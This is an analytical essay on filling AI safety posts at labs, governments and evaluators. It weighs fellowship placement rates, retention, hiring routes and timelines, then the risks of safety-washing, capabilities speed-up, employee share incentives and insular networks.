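About 80% of MATS alumni now work in AI safety or security, by the programme's own count. Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, found roughly the same figure from the profiles of more than 600 participants and alumni of nine fellowships. Clay calls this figure a rough indication. It rests on quick judgements about who counts as working in AI safety, and it covers only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn.

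AI safety work also includes much more than jobs at labs or in government. In a 2024 MATS survey of its alumni, 78% of respondents were doing alignment research, but only 49% had a job or internship in it. The other 29% were working independently, which gives them no say in what a lab does. Only 46% of alumni responded, so the results depend heavily on who answered. If none of the others had a job or internship in alignment, the share among all alumni would be about 22%, though that assumption is surely too pessimistic.

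Most of the alumni who stayed in the field work at nonprofits, according to Clay. If 80 out of 100 stay and more than half of those are at nonprofits, fewer than 40 do safety work anywhere else, including labs, governments and universities. Clay also estimated that 4.5% work at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Some of the nonprofit jobs matter a great deal for the period of automated alignment research, especially those at evaluators such as METR, but many don't give access to a lab or a minister.

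Anthropic's four-month fellowship leads to lab jobs more directly. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work full-time on safety at the company. The figure was over 40% for the first cohort, which Anthropic had planned as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. The programme does little for companies with few safety staff, such as xAI.

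The Horizon Fellowship places experts in AI, biotechnology and other technologies in US federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship* (2026). Horizon's job advert *Senior Program Associate* reports more than 80 placements since 2022, another 35 fellows in 2026, and a placement rate of 100%, which means that every fellow found a host, possibly a think tank. Horizon has also reported that all its alumni went on to full-time policy or public service jobs or to graduate programmes. The share who stay in government must be lower, since some alumni are students or work at think tanks.

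None of these figures has a control group. A programme that accepts one applicant in twenty, or one in sixty, is choosing people who might well have found a good job without it. The best evidence on this comes from outside AI. In *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025) followed 2,141 fellows and unsuccessful finalists from four US public service fellowships. They compared the change in the fellows' employment after the programme with the change in the finalists' employment, which removes the effect of any fixed differences between the two groups.

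Linos and colleagues found that fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job in the year after the programme. The gap then shrank but lasted at least eight years, so a fellowship can change where people work for years. But 57% of the finalists also worked in government at some point, so a programme would greatly overstate its effect if it took credit for every alumnus in government. The study counted any job in federal, state or local government and didn't measure whether fellows gained authority.

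### From 100 fellows to a post

Suppose 100 people start a fellowship in the summer of 2027. At the rates above, 80 of them stay in AI safety. Suppose also that 35 of the 100 join a lab, a government body or an outside evaluator by December 2027. Anthropic hires its own fellows at that rate, so the figure is generous for most other programmes.

The rates for the remaining steps are guesses: 15% of the 35 leave each year, and of those who remain, 10% hold a post with real authority after two years and 40% after five. The table shows what happens if the important decisions come one, three or six years from now.

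| Out of 100 fellows | One year left | Three years left | Six years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in AI safety after the fellowship | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Join a lab, government body or evaluator | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Still work there when the decisions come | 35 | 25 | 16 |
| Hold a post with authority by then | 0 | 2 or 3 | 6 |

With one year left, the 35 start work just as the year ends. With three years left, the programme produces two or three people with authority, and if half of them would have gained that authority anyway, the programme has added only one.

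Authority is a strict requirement, though. A reviewer of AI-written research needs good judgement and the trust of whoever acts on the review, but not control of a budget. Some of the 25 people still in place after three years could do that job well, but an employer would still want to see a good deal of their work before relying on their reviews.

If there are six years left, keeping people matters nearly as much as recruiting them. Cutting annual departures from 15% to 5% raises the final number from 6 to 11, almost as much as doubling the number of fellows would. If 30% leave each year, the final number falls to about 2. A recruiter who focuses only on applications and ignores whether last year's hires are still in their jobs could therefore lose most of the benefit.

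About 95 posts would be empty under the low estimate of how many people are needed. At these rates, filling them would take about 1,500 fellows within six years or about 3,800 within three. People who run training programmes expected AI safety research fellowships to admit 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026 alone, so there seem to be plenty of recruits.

However, the rates can't hold for that many people. If 35% of 2,000 fellows joined a lab, government body or evaluator, that would be 700 hires a year, but Olson counted only about 370 safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. Organisations that lack supervisors won't hire 700 newcomers a year. Adding fellows would mostly lower the share who get hired, unless someone also creates jobs for them or frees senior people to supervise them.

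### Generalists and managers

Many posts with authority over budgets, staff or release decisions are management jobs, yet the field mostly trains researchers. People who run these programmes counted about 300 places in 2026 for everyone else, such as project managers, recruiters, chiefs of staff and founders, compared with the 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows. They say a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies may attract hundreds of applicants but only zero to five qualified ones. The people MATS interviewed saw growing demand for "amplifiers", who manage projects across organisations and turn technical work into action, especially in policy.

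A shortage of managers could do more damage than a shortage of researchers. An evaluation organization with money and willing recruits still can't grow if nobody can manage its hiring, office and contracts with labs. AI may also be able to do much of a junior researcher's work before it can win an executive's trust or settle a dispute between two teams.

This evidence comes largely from people who run or are launching programmes for generalists, and who therefore have some interest in finding a shortage. Employers may cause part of the shortage themselves. Experienced professionals who tried to move into AI safety describe long hiring processes and questions that test their knowledge of the community more than their ability to do the job. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. If a manager with 15 years' experience is available today, a shorter hiring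 process would fill the post faster than a training programme.

Some people with hiring experience reply that they can teach a researcher to manage people but can't teach a manager enough to set research priorities. That is a good reason to choose a researcher to run an alignment team. It matters less when hiring an evaluator's head of operations or an adviser who can ask technical colleagues for help.

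### Faster routes

The quickest way to get a safety-minded person into a senior post is to persuade someone who already holds one. Mowshowitz lists Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, among the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*. They already have authority that most of the 100 fellows would never get. By the estimate above, persuading three people like them would do as much as putting 100 recruits through a fellowship three years before the decisions.

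But it's hard to know when persuasion has worked. An executive may sincerely want a way to slow AI development and still refuse to give up computing power when a competitor is ahead. Persuasion also can't supply people to read thousands of research results or inspect a lab's monitoring.

Experienced researchers can fill those jobs sooner than newcomers, because they have the skills and often the references. Programmes already exist for some of them. cleverhack lists an Anthropic residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders, and a MATS residency of 6 to 24 months for up to 30 researchers a year who can work independently. Evaluators such as METR also have posts for them. The field loses least when the person comes from a crowded team, or from independent research that nobody is using.

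Moving into the US government is slower. *Building AI surge capacity* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025) found that even the expedited routes for bringing in outside experts during an AI crisis routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance usually takes several more months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take from six months to over a year. People who aren't US citizens generally can't get a clearance, which excludes many AI experts working in America. As with vetting in Britain, an expert could spend most of a short crunch time waiting.

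Each of the three most promising hiring routes also has a limit of its own:

- Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an outside organisation can lend someone to an agency and share the cost. The law excludes for-profit companies, so the frontier labs can't use it.
- An agency can appoint an expert or consultant from a private company, but that person can't do work that its regular employees already do.
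- Schedule A, a hiring authority for special cases, allows a wider range of work. But it has no way to share the cost, so a lab employee might have to take a large pay cut.

Conflict-of-interest rules make moving into government even harder for lab staff who hold shares. Few will want to sell their stake for a job that lasts a few months, and some restrictions on their later work could last much longer.

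To avoid these delays, the Institute for Law & AI proposes a National AI Reserve Corps. The government would choose experts, give them clearances and train them together before a crisis, while they kept their normal jobs. Agencies could also set up contracts in advance. Setting up a contract with a pool of suppliers takes several months or more, but an agency can then order work from them within weeks, or a month or two at most. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already uses such contracts for disasters.

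Reservists would normally serve up to 130 days a year, roughly half the working days, and the proposal is meant for emergencies that last days or weeks. They could explain a break-in or help contain a runaway agent, but they would be less useful for supervising a lab through a year of automated research. Their employers might also need them in a crisis and refuse to release them. Several researchers at frontier labs told the institute that they would be less willing to join if the Department of Homeland Security ran the corps.

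An evaluator could keep a smaller list of its own without waiting for Congress. Since organisations hire people they have worked with, it could give promising candidates short paid projects now and agree in advance how quickly they would join. This would get the skills test, the references and the contract done before crunch time, though it wouldn't give the candidates authority.

### When to recruit and when to do the work

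The philosopher Toby Ord's 2014 paper *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* sets out the classic case for recruiting early. Ord argues that the main reason to delay direct research is "nearsightedness", meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to know what will help. Someone who spends ten years on the wrong problem has wasted much of that work. Recruiting is better done early, because an hour spent on it could produce a hundred hours of work later, and the recruits can work on whatever turns out to matter.

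Ord gives similar reasons to improve skills and correct a movement's direction early. Some research also has to start early because its later stages depend on earlier ones. Ord warns that growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

This advice assumed that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. Recruiting adds less research if the time is shorter. In a simple example, a senior researcher spends six months training three recruits, who need a year before they are useful and then each do half as much as a senior researcher. With one year left, the field loses six months of senior work and gains nothing. With three years left, the recruits do the equivalent of three years of senior work, and with six years left, they do seven and a half. Their work exceeds the six months spent training them if more than about 16 months are left.

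The recruits' value also depends on what AI can do by then. If AI has taken over most junior work and each recruit does only a tenth as much as a senior researcher, the break-even point moves to two years and eight months. Recruits with good research taste, whose judgement AI can't easily replace, would make up for their training much sooner.

Ord has since revised the advice. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord thinks that training students, changing careers and seeking promotion in a large organisation will mostly be worth less than quicker options if only the next three years matter. But Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five, defining it as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. A project that needs five years therefore keeps about 80% of its expected value, and Ord thinks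 people who focus on AI risk probably undervalue such projects. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, though Wiblin reports that in August Ord couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months.

The deadline for these posts is earlier than Ord's, because people need to be in place when AI starts doing most of the research at a lab. Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures puts near-full automation at the end of 2027, when the engineer would only just be starting work. Someone who gives a 30% chance to crunch time arriving in one year, 30% to three years and 40% to six would expect 100 fellows to fill about three posts in time. About three quarters of that figure comes from the six-year case, so recruiting juniors now helps mainly if crunch time comes late.

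*Allocating risk mitigation across time* argues for preparing for AI that comes early. More people will probably work on the problem later, so extra work is worth more now, while few are doing it. If AI comes soon, there won't be time for others to join and do what today's workers left undone. This favours moving experienced people into labs, governments and evaluators now. But they could also train recruits, so each move may slow the growth in trained people that would help if crunch time comes late.

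## Could staffing AI companies with safety-minded people do harm?

Some people who worry about catastrophic risk from AI think that safety-minded staff at the frontier labs do more harm than good. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the training programme AI Safety Camp, argued in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024) that a safety researcher who joins OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind should expect to make things worse. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can.) Ellen doubts that safety researchers can catch up with engineers who keep making the systems larger and connecting them to more of the world. But much of the argument is about what companies do with their safety staff, so it could hold even if the research is good.

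### Making a company look safer than it is

Ellen thinks companies use safety work to lobby politicians, sell to consumers, and recruit idealistic engineers who then make the models more capable. Critics call this safety-washing. Celia Ford points out in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that, unlike tobacco companies, which played down the dangers of smoking, AI companies warn that their technology could be catastrophic and then offer their safety research as a reason to let them build it before somebody worse does.

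There is some evidence that a reputation for safety helps with hiring. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 for much the same job at Anthropic, Fortune (2024) took this as a sign that researchers were starting to weigh a company's commitment to safety as well as pay, which ran as high as $10 million. But the same article suggests that companies lose talent when safety staff resign in protest. So safety staff can also damage the reputation they give a company, if they are willing to leave and say why.

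Ellen also criticised 80,000 Hours, whose job board listed product engineering and IT support jobs at the labs as handpicked for doing good. The organisation removed one of the jobs Ellen had flagged. Benjamin Hilton replied for the organisation that working at a lab, even outside safety, could be the best step for some people. Another reader asked whether such recommendations lent the organisation's good name to the labs.

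80,000 Hours has since become more cautious. Arden Koehler (2024), who works there, wrote that events over the previous year had made it more concerned about the labs. Its revised advice, in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), is "it's complicated". The article still counts some jobs in safety research, information security, governance and release policy among the best available. But it says that most jobs at these companies, from building larger models to marketing and fundraising, mainly speed up AI. It advises readers to avoid those jobs unless they feel "awesome" about the company's leaders. On jobs outside safety, 80,000 Hours is now fairly close to Ellen's position.

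80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* says that people who already work at a lab have rare influence that "may disappear soon". Two of its three examples are people who left OpenAI and then used what they had learned there: Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*.

A common reply to Ellen is that somebody else will take the job. One commenter on Ellen's post expected the replacement to be less skilled and less worried about safety, and the safety-washing to continue almost as well as before. Ellen answered that this treats a collective choice as an individual one, and that if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations all stopped recommending the labs, a whole community would notice that something was wrong.

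The answer therefore depends on what would happen if safety-minded people withdrew together. xAI competes with the other labs despite having had only two or three safety staff in March, so a company can evidently manage without the credibility such staff provide. A boycott would probably leave more companies looking like xAI. It would hurt Anthropic more than the other labs, because Anthropic relies more on its reputation for safety. Safety-washing is therefore a bigger concern at Anthropic, which is also where one more safety researcher adds least to the safeguards.

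### Speeding up AI by accident

The best-known case of safety work that advanced AI in general is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give more like the ones they prefer. This made models easier to control, but people also buy and build on models that do what they ask, so the technique arguably sped up the whole field, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. The organisation still guesses that much alignment research reduces risk on balance, and says that people disagree strongly about which research does.

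A rough calculation shows how much a safety researcher would have to speed up capabilities to do net harm. Suppose a leading lab has 1,000 capabilities researchers and hires one more. In Greenblatt's formula, progress is proportional to labour^0.55, so 0.1% more labour speeds up progress by about 0.055%. Over two years, that brings crunch time forward by 0.4 days. The roughly 1,400 people working on AI safety would each lose 0.4 days of preparation, or about 1.5 person-years in total. A safety researcher contributes two person-years in that time, so their work would have to speed up capabilities about 1.3 times as much as a typical capabilities researcher's before it did more harm than good.

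This assumes that the lab sets the pace for everyone, that the job would otherwise have stayed empty, and that all safety work is equally useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback may well have passed the threshold, but most alignment papers probably haven't. The average paper also matters less than the rare discovery that everyone adopts.

The case for safety-minded people taking capabilities jobs is much weaker on the same numbers, because the field loses 1.5 person-years and gets no safety research in return. A commenter who favoured such jobs argued that these employees see projects that the safety team may not know about, and that colleagues find it harder to dismiss a worried engineer than a worried "AI safety person". Both points are plausible, but an employee would need a lot of influence to make up for the loss.

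Automated research makes safety and capabilities work harder to separate. Tools that help agents run alignment experiments will usually help them run capabilities experiments too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Someone who builds excellent research agents for the alignment team at such a company should expect the other teams to copy them. A test for deception is less useful to those teams, though with good monitoring a company may decide to use agents it would otherwise consider too risky.

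Companies can also steer safety-minded people into other work. Ellen had heard, at third hand, that Google managers were making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their hours on the Gemini models, but could not confirm it. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing jobs to try out for other roles. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from commercial work but that this was probably harder now. These reports are weak evidence that companies often reassign safety staff who don't want to move. Some people may also switch to other work willingly, which would be harder for an outsider to notice.

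### Shares, colleagues and secrecy

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 shows how much money can depend on an employee's judgement. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), the offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue. The shares closed 17% higher on the first day, which implied a value of about $1.75 trillion.

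Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports that staff held options to buy about 1.8 billion shares at an average of $2.91, plus over 1.1 billion other share awards. At the offer price, these were worth nearly $250 billion. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, so the average holding was worth over $40 million. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*, gives the same figure. Early employees hold far more than recent ones, but Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 people have holdings worth more than $10 million.

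The 2.9 billion options and awards average about 550,000 for each of the 5,300 employees. If delaying a model lowered the share price by 1%, the average employee would lose roughly $450,000. An employee who has to judge whether that model is safe would therefore have a large financial incentive to approve it.

*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. On the first trading day, employees, officers and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and further batches become available in stages from 15 December. The founders may have to wait up to a year. Until they can sell, staff can't protect themselves against a fall in the share price.

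Anyone who sold early may regret it. In February, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described a plan to let some employees sell shares, and Anthropic's valuation more than quadrupled in the next nine months. Colleagues who remember that may keep their shares even when they can sell.

Employees who pledge shares to charity also have a stake in the share price. About half of Anthropic's staff do so through a scheme in which the company matches longer-serving employees' pledges three to one and newer employees' pledges one to one. Canelakes cites an estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion, less than a tenth of what they hold. Because both the pledges and the match are in shares, a fall in the price means less money for causes that employees care about, which may include AI safety. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares,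 worth about $112 billion at the offer price. The prospectus describes those pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

Staff shareholdings could also affect who controls the company. According to Anthropic's *S-1* prospectus, a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. The founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and employees get a special class of shares that can vote only on certain questions. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, this safeguard against financial pressure depends partly on founders and employees who are under that pressure.

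The best reply is that wealth can make people more independent. An engineer who has sold $10 million of shares doesn't need next month's salary, and can refuse an order or resign more easily than a colleague with a mortgage and no savings. Most of the selling restrictions should end by late 2027, when Todd's extrapolation puts near-full automation. Jacob Coxon resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so even people who can't yet sell sometimes leave. However, the motives of those who stay are harder to judge, because an employee who honestly thinks the company is doing well behaves just like one who has come to think so because they own shares.

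Staff face social as well as financial pressure. Several people warned 80,000 Hours that new employees may come to take the risks less seriously because everyone around them does. The organisation doubts that many would completely reverse their views, and notes that colleagues can also change someone's mind with good arguments. But people who don't believe in a company's plans are less likely to join or stay, so a newcomer hears mostly from people who do.

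Safety-minded employees can also influence their colleagues. A commenter on Ellen's post argued that beliefs within an organisation tend to converge, so a persuasive employee who keeps saying that AI could kill everyone can shift their colleagues' views. Evan Hubinger still publicly put that risk above 10% while he was Anthropic's head of alignment science. No study has followed safety researchers' views before and after they join a lab, so it's unclear whether the lab usually changes their views more than they change their colleagues'.

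Secrecy makes both effects hard to check. OpenAI's old exit agreements barred people from mentioning that the agreements existed. A former employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, legal and communications staff reviewed OpenAI's research papers and mostly commented on how a paper would look. Researchers avoided some projects because they expected a refusal. A former researcher also said that claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. A researcher in this position may keep their original views and still publish a misleading selection of results.

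### One small network

Employers in AI safety already rely heavily on personal recommendations, and they have more reason to when they are in a hurry. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a research team, told Transformer that choosing someone familiar is "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger. A few hundred friends, colleagues and former housemates could therefore end up with most of the posts in labs, governments and auditing bodies.

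The money also comes from a small circle. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025. It is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours and the main funder of Transformer, which published Ford's criticism. 80,000 Hours discloses that the foundation's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. One of the foundation's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz, invested early in Anthropic, although he and his wife moved that stake into a nonprofit last year to avoid profiting from it, according to Pollard. The same circle funds training, career advice, some of the research and some of the journalism about the field, though none of this shows that anyone acted badly.

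Safety-minded staff may share blind spots. Ford cites researchers who compared work on AI scheming to the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, in which scientists hoping to find language in apes read too much into the animals' behavior. The critics take scheming seriously, which is why they want stricter evidence. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has similarly said that the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders account for the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer models' internal workings.

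Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of serious flaws. If three reviewers make independent mistakes, only 0.8% of flaws get past all three. But if everyone trained in the same approach misses the same 10% of flaws, and only their remaining mistakes are independent, about 10% get past all three. Adding a fourth reviewer from the same background barely helps. Adding an outsider who independently misses half of all flaws cuts the figure to about 5%. With these made-up numbers, a much weaker reviewer with a different background helps more than another strong one with the same background.

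Several readers of the Transformer article thought the criticism of insularity was out of date. They pointed out that training organisations now advertise on LinkedIn, that most MATS fellows publish at mainstream conferences, and that the UK institute had offered £15 million in grants, which covered only half the projects it wanted to fund. One doubted that universities would do any better in a fair comparison. Another defended the insularity, arguing that fast-moving fields need a close group and that committees would ruin them.

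Broader recruitment doesn't help much if newcomers have to agree with everyone else once they arrive. An anonymous reader commented on a later Transformer article, *The AI safety movement needs normies*, that hired outsiders who don't accept the field's pessimism are made to feel "crazy or ostracized". This is only one comment, but an employer could easily find out whether it is typical by asking the people it has hired from elsewhere, and those who left.

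*AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*, objected that governments were turning to a young technical field whose agenda was too narrow. A more varied group of AI safety researchers would still have no democratic authority, and a coordinated effort to place them in influential jobs could look like an attempt to get around elected officials.

At a company, though, the alternative to a safety-minded employee is usually another employee, who is also unelected. The public's views may also be closer to those of safety researchers than to those of the companies, since most Americans do not want AI to continue on its current path, according to Transformer. That supports caution more than it supports any particular group's plan for achieving it. The objection is stronger in government, where an official who shares the network's views may give a minister only the options the network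 likes.

### When the objections would win

Some companies may have safety staff who can't change any decision that matters but still reassure regulators, customers and recruits. This is safety-washing, and it would defeat the case for joining such a company. Candidates can ask what the safety team stopped or delayed in the past year, and if nobody can name anything, the candidates should probably work elsewhere. Outside reviewers who can publish their findings make it harder for a company to use its safety team as proof that it is safe. Safety staff can also refuse to appear in recruitment material.

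The worry about advancing capabilities is reason enough to turn down most jobs outside safety, unless the person would have unusual influence or the company is so much more careful than its rivals that helping it win would reduce the risk. It would also be reason enough to turn down a safety job whose main product is a better general-purpose research agent. The usual safeguards don't help much here, so the person has to choose work such as monitoring or testing for deception, and leave if managers move them to something else.

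Financial pressure matters most for people who judge whether a model is safe to release. If owning shares led them to approve models they would have rejected as outsiders, their expertise would only make bad decisions more credible. A company could pay these few people in cash or require them to sell their shares on a fixed schedule. It could also have someone with no financial stake review the same evidence. It would probably have to pay the employees a lot to make up for losing the chance to make millions.

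Social pressure is harder to regulate. 80,000 Hours advises staff to keep friends and intellectual influences outside the company, and to stay financially and psychologically ready to quit. A public record of a person's views also helps, because readers can compare it with what the person says later. Joe Carlsmith set out views on safety-focused people working at companies like Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, before starting there in late 2025 to help design Claude's character.

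Legal protection makes speaking up less risky, but it may not cover everyone who needs it. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but its main protections are for staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents. A capabilities engineer who discovers a secret project might not qualify. Protection from dismissal also doesn't compensate employees if their shares lose value.

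Hiring from a small network would do more harm than good if its members shared a mistaken theory of how AI behaves and also held the posts meant to catch that mistake. Varied recruitment helps most in those posts. If a lab, an institute and an auditor all hire their reviewers from the same fellowship, their three reviews are closer to one independent opinion than to three. At least one of them should hire a reviewer from a field such as aviation safety, security or statistics, and give that person enough authority to delay a decision. Organisations that place people in government should also publish whom they place and who pays for it, so that voters and legislators can object.
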